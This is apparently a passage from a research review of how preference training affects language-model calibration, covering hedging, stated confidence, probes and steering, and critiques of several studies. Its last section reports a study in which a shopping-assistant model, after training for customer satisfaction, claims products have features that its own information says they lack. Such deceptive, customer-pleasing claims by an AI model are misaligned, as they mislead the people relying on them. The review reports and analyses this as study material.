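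The researchers would count hedges and ask separately for confidence scores. They would compare the copies on questions that all of them got right or all of them got wrong, since one copy might hedge less simply because it had become more accurate.

Suppose the SFT model hedges in 30% of its answers. After training, a copy trained with the ordinary reward hedges in 5%, and a copy trained with a reward that ignores hedges does so in 20%. The ordinary reward's penalty for hedging would then account for 15 of the 25 percentage points lost, and the rest of the training for the other 10. If both copies ended up at 5%, the penalty would have made no difference to the hedging rate, even if tests of the reward model clearly showed that the penalty existed.

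The researchers could measure the effect of right-or-wrong rewards in the same way, by adding them to some of the runs. They could also test the base and SFT models to see how much overconfidence existed before preference training. To measure the own-answer effect, they could ask the model about each answer twice, once with the answer in the user's turn and once with it in the assistant's turn.

Researchers could build much of this from existing work. Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from a reward model, which gives two versions of the model that score hedges differently. Researchers would have to rescale the rewards, because the removal can narrow the gaps between scores.

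No study described here has run the full experiment. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that inflate stated confidence, and proposes comparing pretrained, SFT and RLHF versions as a next step. That comparison would show at which training stage the inflation appears, but not which part of the reward causes it.

Damani and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reward, because they trained the same base model on the same questions with two different rewards. One scored only the answer, while the other also scored the stated confidence and produced much better calibration. But only the model trained with the second reward stated its confidence during training, so the two models differed in more than the reward. The experiment also didn't involve human preferences or verbal hedges.

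The closest match is Leng and colleagues' work with Llama 3. They trained the same SFT model twice, once with the original reward model and once with a corrected one. Only training with the original pushed nearly all the model's numerical confidence scores to the top of the scale. The comparison did not cover hedges in ordinary answers.

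## What models represent internally when they overstate their confidence

When a model overstates its confidence, whatever the cause, its hidden activations may still contain a more accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. If they don't, developers could lower the model's stated confidence to match its average accuracy, but this wouldn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

### What probes and steering can prove

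A probe can outperform a model's stated confidence even when the model has no unreported information about its own accuracy. Researchers fit the probe to many questions with known answers, so it learns how often that particular model is right. The model may never have had such feedback on its confidence scores. A fair comparison would therefore rescale the stated scores against known results first. Because this rescaling can lower ECE without changing how the scores rank the answers, a higher AUROC for the probe is stronger evidence of unreported information than a lower ECE.

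The probe may also have learned which questions are hard rather than whether the model's answer to a particular question is right, a concern that also applied to Ghosh and colleagues' probes.

Even a real correctness signal may not influence what the model writes. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found information about both correctness and stated confidence at several positions in the text where steering did not change the stated confidence.

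Steering has the opposite weakness. It can show that a direction in the activations controls the model's stated confidence, but not that the direction contains an accurate estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar looked for signals of accuracy and stated confidence in the same models. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked only for a confidence rating. To measure accuracy, they ran each question 50 times. They fitted a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

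In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 after the researchers grouped questions by accuracy. On test questions, this kind of probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and a separate probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations therefore contained enough information to predict the model's accuracy fairly well before it began to answer.

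The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 0 means the directions are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for accurate confidence statements but doesn't use it when making them.

A right angle between two directions doesn't prove that the signals are unrelated. On a chart of people's height and weight, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore tested what happened when they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its predictive power, depending on the layer. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of directions was 0.40, and in most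 layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36.

These checks support the claim that the signals are largely separate, but their geometry doesn't explain why the model never learned to connect them. If a model's confidence scores barely follow its accuracy, probes for confidence and accuracy will naturally detect different signals.

Reward bias can't have created a gap between the accuracy signal and stated confidence in a base model, because a base model hasn't had preference training. Preference training could still widen such a gap or raise all the stated scores.

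Miao and Ungar also asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in a single response. For this comparison, they computed the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it did both tasks, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high confidence were also typical of low accuracy.

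They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem push confidence up. The name may be misleading, because the combined prompt asked for the rating first and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem was apparently enough to reverse the relationship. These figures, like the near-zero cosine, come from the Qwen base model.

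#### Steering instruction-tuned models

Miao and Ungar steered the models with the stated-confidence direction to test whether it has any effect. They built the direction from 11 versions of the rating prompt, including one that told the model to assume it was probably wrong and one that gave no advice about confidence. They compared high and low ratings of the same question, so differences between questions cannot explain the direction. But the instructions also differed, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

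Directions from the base models also changed the confidence of their instruction-tuned versions:

| Instruction-tuned model | Strong negative steering | No steering | Strong positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 88% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 63% | 90% |

Miao and Ungar suggest that instruction-tuned models may also be overconfident because they fail to express an accuracy signal they already have. Their experiment does not establish this, because they transferred the direction for stated confidence and not the accuracy probe. It shows that the stated number is still controlled in a similar way after later training, but not that the accuracy signal survived.

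Another experiment used the accuracy probe to predict how often the model would answer each math problem correctly, then steered the model's stated confidence toward that prediction. Expected calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The probe's information is therefore good enough to improve calibration, but the result doesn't show that the model could use it without help, because the probe supplied the estimate and steering made the model repeat it.

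### Probes compared with other measures of confidence

In more recent models, the advantage of probes ranges from nothing to quite large. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests them on forecasts of news events and on competition math. Its researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Eternis, which makes one of the forecasting models. The table compares their probes with the models' stated confidence or, for math, with the best alternative they tried:

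| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Alternative AUROC | Probe ECE | Alternative ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 (stated) | 0.044 | 0.093 (stated) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 (stated) | 0.054 | 0.287 (stated) |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 (stated) | 0.102 | 0.255 (stated) |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 0.894 | 0.752 (token probability) | 0.083 | 0.270 (rescaled token probability) |
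| Qwen3-8B with calibration training, math | 0.929 | 0.865 (token probability) | 0.143 | 0.125 (rescaled stated) |

For the Eternis model, the probe cut ECE by about half but separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than stated confidence did. This result gives no evidence that the model internally represented better information about which forecasts would fail. The stated scores were on the wrong scale, especially above 50%, and the probe had learned the right scale from known outcomes. Rescaling the stated scores might have worked as well. In the last row of the table, rescaled stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe.

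The GLM models provide better evidence of unreported information because their probes had clearly higher AUROCs. Some of this advantage could come from the probes detecting answers or probabilities that the models had already written in their reasoning. After the researchers removed those responses, the AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The smaller advantage could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval included zero.

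On math, the probes also did much better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They used activations from just before the final answer, after the model had worked through the problem. This is useful for detecting errors, but it doesn't show that the model could have stated the same estimate at the start.

The forecasting prompts included news articles, which may have made the probe's task easier. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore do fairly well just by detecting whether the articles pointed to a clear answer. That signal would be useful, but it would reflect the evidence in the prompt rather than a judgment about the model's own knowledge.

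### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that Gemma 3 27B forms a confidence estimate while it answers and retrieves it later, rather than working it out only when asked. They showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a newline and a request for a confidence label. In models of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so whatever the model represents at the newline can't be a response to the request.

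Steering at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the strongest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the model states its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with the model forming an estimate at the newline and then moving it to the colon.

The researchers also took the newline's activations from a low-confidence question and inserted them into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect.

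They then blocked connections between positions to trace the path. In a version with a short prompt, blocking the colon's connection to the newline changed the first token of the reply in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking the colon's direct connections to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Since the first token usually stayed the same even with the newline blocked, the model probably has other routes as well.

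Stated confidence reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the newline explained 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence was less reliable than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Overconfidence could therefore arise because the estimate at the newline is already too high, or because the later steps that turn it into a label raise it. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments don't separate these possibilities. Gemma was also only mildly miscalibrated in their main test, with an ECE of 0.12, so it may not be the best model for finding the source of severe overconfidence.

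Sometimes a model's confidence is largely fixed before it answers. In the forecasting study, a larger Eternis model had to answer without reasoning. Its average stated confidence on each question was close to what it stated after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for model components that raise confidence at the point where the model states it. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation, changing only the wrong answer to the correct one.

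The researchers needed a measure of confidence that didn't depend on the single number the model wrote. Before it writes a token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. They averaged the logits for six high ratings (70 to 99) and subtracted the average for six low ratings (0 to 30). When they swapped the answers, changes in this difference correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

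The researchers then estimated how much every connection between a model's components contributed to the high-minus-low difference. Removing the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, eliminated 74% to 79% of the difference. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

Of the ten components most important to Qwen's stated confidence, only three were also among the ten most important for retrieving the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that stated confidence comes from a mechanism that is poorly connected to the model's factual knowledge.

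However, they identified this circuit using only wrong answers for which inserting the true answer sharply lowered confidence. Other replacements lowered it by similar amounts. In Qwen, the true answer lowered the high-minus-low difference by 8.5 points on average, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7 and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. In these cases, the model seems to have been more confident in its original answer than in any replacement, true or false. The position of the answer can't explain this, because the replacements also appeared in the assistant's turn.

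The researchers conclude that the circuit is largely insensitive to whether an answer is correct. That may be true of this circuit, but they had left out the cases in which the true answer raised confidence. When they analyzed those cases separately, the ten most important components were completely different, so the models may have other components that do respond to correctness.

#### When low calibration error is misleading

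The researchers then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and less famous people and things, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111, and Llama's fell from 0.570 to 0.020, near the ideal of 0.

But a constant confidence that matches the model's accuracy also gives a very low ECE, as in the earlier example of a model that always states 55%. Suppose a model is right with probability p and always states p as its confidence. Its squared error is (1 − p)² when it is right and p² when it is wrong, so its average, the Brier score, is

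p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and always reports 20% confidence has a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's Brier score after steering was 0.161, so if it answered about 20% of the questions correctly, its confidence scores were no more useful than a constant 20%.

The results at other steering strengths support this interpretation:

| Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
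|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering at 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering at 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Same average activations for every question | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE but worsened the Brier score. Steering affected only the confidence ratings, so accuracy can't have changed, and the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the test shown in the last row, the researchers replaced the output of each of the ten components with the same average for every question, which removes anything these components contribute about a particular answer. The results were almost identical to steering at 0.6.

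Steering at 0.5 was therefore probably better for users, even though its ECE was three times as high. Qwen's results don't show the same warning sign, because its ECE and Brier score were lowest at the same steering strength.

These interventions show that a small part of a model can have a large effect on its stated confidence, but not that lowering that confidence reveals a better estimate inside the model. Platt scaling, a standard way to refit confidence scores to known results, reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008 on half of the same questions without changing the model.

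### Hedges and the spread of sampled answers

Models may express uncertainty differently in ordinary wording than when asked for a number. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the doubt in models' wording with how much their answers varied. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions.

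They had another language model score how much doubt each answer expressed. To measure the tested model's own uncertainty, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If a model says Port Vila five times and Luganville five times, the semantic entropy is about 0.69. If it says Luganville nine times and Port Vila once, the figure is 0.33. If it says Luganville every time, it is 0, even though every answer is wrong.

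The wording followed this measure only loosely. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. For Mistral, it was 0.46, 0.24 and 0.15.

The lowest figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. If a model responds "I don't know" every time, its wording is very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is low because the responses all mean the same thing. Llama refused to answer 43% of the PopQA questions and 5% of the TriviaQA questions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that consistent refusals are a problem with the entropy measure rather than the model.

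Hedges can be informative even when they match semantic entropy weakly. Ji and colleagues used each measure to detect false answers. In five of the nine combinations of model and question set, the doubt expressed in the wording had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. Using both gave the highest AUROC in eight of the nine, so each measure contained some information about errors that the other lacked. Both could be poor guides, though. For example, Llama's wording had an AUROC of only 0.54 on NQ-Open.

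Ji and colleagues also found a single direction that strongly affects the wording. They compared average activations on questions the model was about to answer with doubt and questions it was about to answer confidently, much as Fein and colleagues did to find the hedging direction in reward models. Adding this direction made the models' answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found using TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets.

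If one direction controls a language model's wording this much, preference training could in principle remove many of its hedges with a fairly simple change, without affecting how much its answers vary. Ji and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they can't tell whether that happened.

### Evidence against a better hidden estimate

Some probes give no better estimate than the model's output already does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They recorded a stated confidence label and the token probability of the chosen option, which they rescaled to improve its calibration. They also fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer.

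The probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly lower than the 0.62 for token probabilities. This is evidence against the general claim that models have an accurate internal estimate but fail to report it.

The conflict with Miao and Ungar's result may be smaller than it looks. They predicted a model's average success over 50 attempts, which is less noisy than whether a single answer is right. The probe's position may also matter. In other experiments on Gemma, reported in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steering at the newline after the answer changed stated confidence, but steering at the last token before the answer had no effect. A probe at that newline might have found a stronger correctness signal. The questions may also have been unusually difficult for Gemma to judge. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the same kind of questions, but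 outside researchers can't examine its activations.

The Gemma activations predicted the two measures of confidence better than they predicted correctness. They explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% in stated confidence. When the researchers already had the activations, adding one measure did little to improve their predictions of the other. The researchers interpret both measures as incomplete readings of a richer internal representation.

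This interpretation fits another result from the forecasting study. When the researchers removed or added news articles, the probe's estimate and the model's stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Both seem to depend on some of the same information.

But neither result shows that models have a single confidence signal. A set of activations contains thousands of numbers, so it could easily hold two separate signals and still predict both measures. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 across the four models Kumaran and colleagues tested. The largely separate directions that Miao and Ungar found could exist within the same representation.

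The study also tested whether confidence affects what models do. When the researchers added an option to abstain, token probabilities and stated confidence both helped predict which questions each of the four models would decline, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Steering Gemma from low to high confidence reduced its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. However, the researchers built the steering direction by comparing confidence in an answer with confidence in abstaining, so it may directly control part of the decision to abstain.

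A model's stated confidence can reflect a self-assessment that is also related to its decisions, even if the assessment is inaccurate. If preference training raises that assessment as well as making the wording more confident, the model may attempt more questions that it should decline.

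## Whether preference training changes the internal uncertainty as well

Preference training changes a model's token probabilities, usually making them overconfident. Its effect on hidden activations is less clear. Post-trained models seem to keep much of their base models' internal representation of truth, but the main evidence concerns simple statements, not the models' own answers.

### Token probabilities and temperature

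OpenAI reported the change in token probabilities early, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4 before and after post-training (all the stages after pretraining). On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterward.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) described a milder version of the problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their RLHF model also looked poorly calibrated, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely fixed the calibration.

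Temperature controls how sharply a model favors its most likely options. To apply a temperature T, one raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities and values above 1 flatten them. Suppose preference training had the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between two options:

| Confidence before | Confidence after |
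|---|---|
| 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Suppose preference training squares the odds implied by a model's confidence in each answer. If the model was well calibrated before, it becomes overconfident and its expected calibration error (ECE) rises. Its AUROC doesn't change, because the questions stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds and restores the original probabilities exactly.

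With more than two options, changing the temperature can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. If a model splits its probability evenly between two options on one question, its confidence stays at 50% at any temperature. If it gives four options 45%, 20%, 20% and 15% on another question, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises its confidence from 45% to 66%, which moves that question above the first. No information is lost, because applying the inverse temperature restores the original probabilities for both questions.

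The RLHF formula shows when training would have this effect. Training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β). If the reward gap is c times the logarithm of the starting odds, the result is

odds after training = (odds before)^(1 + c/β)

which is a pure change of temperature. This could happen if the reward model finds the same answers plausible as the language model does, and it might, since both typically start from the same SFT model. But if the reward favors some answers for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar name, no single temperature can undo the change.

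### How much a single temperature repairs

Temperature scaling is still widely used, as *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes, but it only partly repairs some newer models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested three models trained with DPO and a fourth, Vicuna 7B, that they list as trained with RLHF. They fitted the temperature on questions from three multiple-choice sets, then measured ECE on other questions from those sets and on a new set, ARC-Challenge:

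| Model | Same sets, original | Same sets, with temperature | New set, original | New set, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |

Fitting a temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error on the familiar sets. On the new set, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for Olmo. Preference training may therefore have done more than sharpen the probabilities uniformly. Alternatively, the base models may already have had errors that no temperature could fix. Fitting a temperature to the base and SFT versions as well would help distinguish these explanations.

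Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal issue for preference-trained models, but they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration. The official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

They attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model favors the chosen response in a training pair more strongly than people did. The same amplification turned a 54% preference into almost no hedging in the earlier example. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

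If that is correct, token probabilities could become overconfident even if the reward model scored hedged answers correctly. The answers in these tests are single letters, so they can't contain a hedge. Overconfident token probabilities are therefore weak evidence that raters or reward models are biased against uncertainty.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 3,000 questions with their right answers. ECE on the familiar sets fell to between 0.024 and 0.065, while accuracy rose by only one to four percentage points. But on the new set, a single temperature worked about as well as fine-tuning for Llama and better for Vicuna. The improvement doesn't show that the models had kept a better internal estimate, because fine-tuning gave them new information about which answers were right.

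### A drop in discrimination

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measured discrimination instead of ECE, using the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each question and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more these lists varied, the more uncertain they took the model to be. In one version, all 12 answers came from the same wording of the question. In another, they used six paraphrases and sampled two answers to each. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of factual questions:

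| Questions and sampling | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA, six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model's AUROC was eight to ten points lower. This looks like a loss of information, because a nearly uniform change in confidence should leave AUROC about the same.

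Sampling can make a sharpened model's probabilities look less informative than they are. If a model gives its most likely answer 95% of the time, all 12 samples will match in 54% of cases. At 99%, they will match in 89% of cases. Many doubtful answers therefore show the same full agreement as certain ones, even though the model's probabilities for them differ. Cox and colleagues also sampled the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities further.

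The paraphrases closed about half of the gap between the two models while barely changing the base model's results. So the chat model still had some information about its errors that repeated answers to a single wording didn't show. The remaining gap could come from a permanent loss of such information or from more ties. Comparing Llama 2's base and chat versions can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF.

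### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A comparison within one family of models gives clearer evidence that preference training has an effect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and, like Ji and colleagues, grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

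In more than 650 tests on trivia and math questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models weren't, and most of those were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a version trained with both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one model family, but it separates the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

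They also suggest a reason. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. Take a group of two-option questions on which a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If a model is right 60% of the time but more confident than that, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its average log loss to 0.673, so training favors the calibrated answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn. Preference training has a different goal, so this argument is no reason to expect calibration afterward.

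The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

When base models worked through math problems step by step, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of their answers. Poor calibration can therefore arise without preference training, although here the error was the opposite of overconfidence.

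#### The effect of a hedge penalty

A penalty for hedging could also change this kind of confidence, but only indirectly. Suppose the starting model answers Port Vila 60% of the time and Luganville 40% of the time. If it hedges equally often on both, a flat penalty makes both answers less hedged without changing the 60:40 split.

Now suppose it hedges 30% of its Port Vila answers and 60% of its Luganville answers, as it might if it were less sure of Luganville. In the earlier example with β at 0.05, training divided the odds of a hedge by 25. Applied to both cities, this leaves relative weights of

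Port Vila: 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3/25) ≈ 0.427

Luganville: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/25) ≈ 0.170

Port Vila's share of the answers rises from 60% to 72%. The model names the city more consistently only because the penalty removed a larger fraction of its Luganville answers than of its Port Vila answers. Its knowledge of Vanuatu need not have changed. A method that measures uncertainty by sampling answers would therefore find less uncertainty after the hedges disappear.

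### Stated numbers compared with token probabilities

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence stated in the output of chat models trained with RLHF was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. If preference training distorted only stated confidence, the token probabilities should have been better calibrated.

This complicates the idea that training makes a model's wording misleading but leaves its internal estimate sound, at least if the internal estimate means the token probabilities. Preference training may affect the confidence numbers a model states much less than the odds between answers, because preference data rarely contains such numbers. Miao and Ungar found largely separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which also suggests that a model's stated number doesn't simply come from its token probabilities.

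However, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than a badly distorted probability and still be too high. It can also be worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as it was for Gemma 3 27B. The comparison could also change if training prompts asked for confidence scores, as they did in Leng and colleagues' second version of PPO.

### Truth in the hidden activations

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden activations of base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

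They showed each model simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States", and asked whether each was true or false. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements gave them a "truthfulness direction". A probe based on this direction classified new statements. For each of six subjects, such as inventors or chemical symbols, they built the probe from the other five. These are the average accuracies for the Llama models:

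| Activations from | Probe built from the same model | Probe built from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | – |
| SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe worked as well on the post-trained models as their own probes did. Du and colleagues also added or subtracted the probe's direction to flip the models' "true" and "false" responses, and the effect was nearly the same as with the models' own directions.

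The same method did find a change in refusal. Adding the Instruct model's own "refusal direction" made it refuse all the harmless requests in the test, up from none, while the base model's refusal direction raised refusals to only 8%. Directions therefore don't always transfer between a base model and its later versions, so a general tendency to transfer can't explain why the truthfulness directions are similar.

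The post-trained models did differ internally from the base models, though. When Du and colleagues inserted a base model's activations for a fact into a post-trained model, the post-trained model could almost always use them. The reverse often failed. They conclude that the old representations of facts still worked, but post-training had added new ones.

These results fit the view that preference training mostly changes what a model writes, but they don't test it closely:

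- A model can represent that "the city of New York is in the United States" is true without representing how likely it is to answer a hard question correctly. The probes judged statements that the researchers supplied, many of them easy.
- The probe's accuracy depends on which side of a cutoff each statement falls. If training raised the model's internal estimate from 70% to 85% for a set of true statements, the accuracy would stay the same.
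- The Llama SFT model came from the Tulu project, while Meta trained the Instruct model separately. The difference between them therefore doesn't isolate preference training.

#### Neurons that act like a temperature

Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the change in token-probability confidence. Earlier research had identified "entropy neurons", which affect how spread out a model's token probabilities are but have little effect on which token is most likely. These neurons work much like a temperature setting, so they could explain a uniform sharpening of the probabilities.

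The base and post-trained models shared most of their entropy neurons, and the shared neurons had very similar weights by the measure used to identify them. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, and leave finding the cause to future work.

This makes one explanation less likely but doesn't quite rule it out. The comparison covered the neurons' weights, but the same neurons could still fire more or less strongly after training because earlier layers had changed.

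### Reasoning models and a doubtful probe result

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about hidden activations. They studied models that write out long reasoning before answering. Developers had trained these models mainly with rewards for checkable answers, examples from stronger reasoning models, or both, so the results don't directly concern preference training.

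The first measure of confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for a model trained only with reinforcement learning, and from 0.110 to 0.183 for one trained only on examples. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for a model trained with both.

They then asked whether the models had lost information about their errors or just failed to express it. For each model, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the question to predict whether the model's answer would be right, and tested it on a fifth of the questions. This probe is closer to measuring an internal correctness signal than Du and colleagues' probe, because it concerns the model's own answers. They report large drops in probe accuracy for models trained only with reinforcement learning or only on examples, and conclude that these models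 had lost the information.

The figures in the May 2025 version of the paper don't support this conclusion:

| Model | Answers right on TriviaQA | Reported probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (before) | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero (after) | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (before) | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B (after) | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MiMo-7B-Base (before) | 45.4% | 53.9% |
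| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (after) | 15.5% | 15.5% |

In nine of ten cases, including four not shown here, the reported probe accuracy equals the share of questions the model answered correctly. Three of the figures are below 50%, although the probe only had to choose between "right" and "wrong". For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been correct about 84% of the time.

The table may repeat the models' own accuracies by mistake, or the probes may have predicted "right" nearly every time, which would give similar figures. In either case, the drops reflect the models' worse answers and aren't reliable evidence about their activations. The increases in ECE come from a separate measurement and don't have this problem.

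Even with correct figures, accuracy would be a poor way to compare probes across training stages, because a probe's accuracy depends on how often the model itself answers correctly. AUROC would avoid this problem.

### What models claim and what they believe

*Machine Bullshit* looks for a gap in another way, by comparing the assertions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their apparent beliefs, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

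In the main test, the model acts as a shopping assistant and has private information about three products. A customer wants a particular feature, and the model's information shows that the cheapest product has it, lacks it, or doesn't specify. Another language model then classifies what the assistant said about the feature. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Information given to the model | Says the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
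|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information given to the model didn't settle the question, the share of responses that left the matter open fell from 62.3% to 9.7%, even though the right level of uncertainty was clear from the text. But the reward was for satisfying a customer, and a customer is more pleased to hear that the cheapest television has the right display. The result shows that rewards can suppress admissions of ignorance, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data does so to the same extent.

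To measure belief, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of the first token in its response. "Belief" here therefore means token-probability confidence, not a reading of the hidden activations. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when the model's claims perfectly follow or perfectly contradict its beliefs, and 1 when the two are unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), so the claims followed the measured beliefs much less closely.

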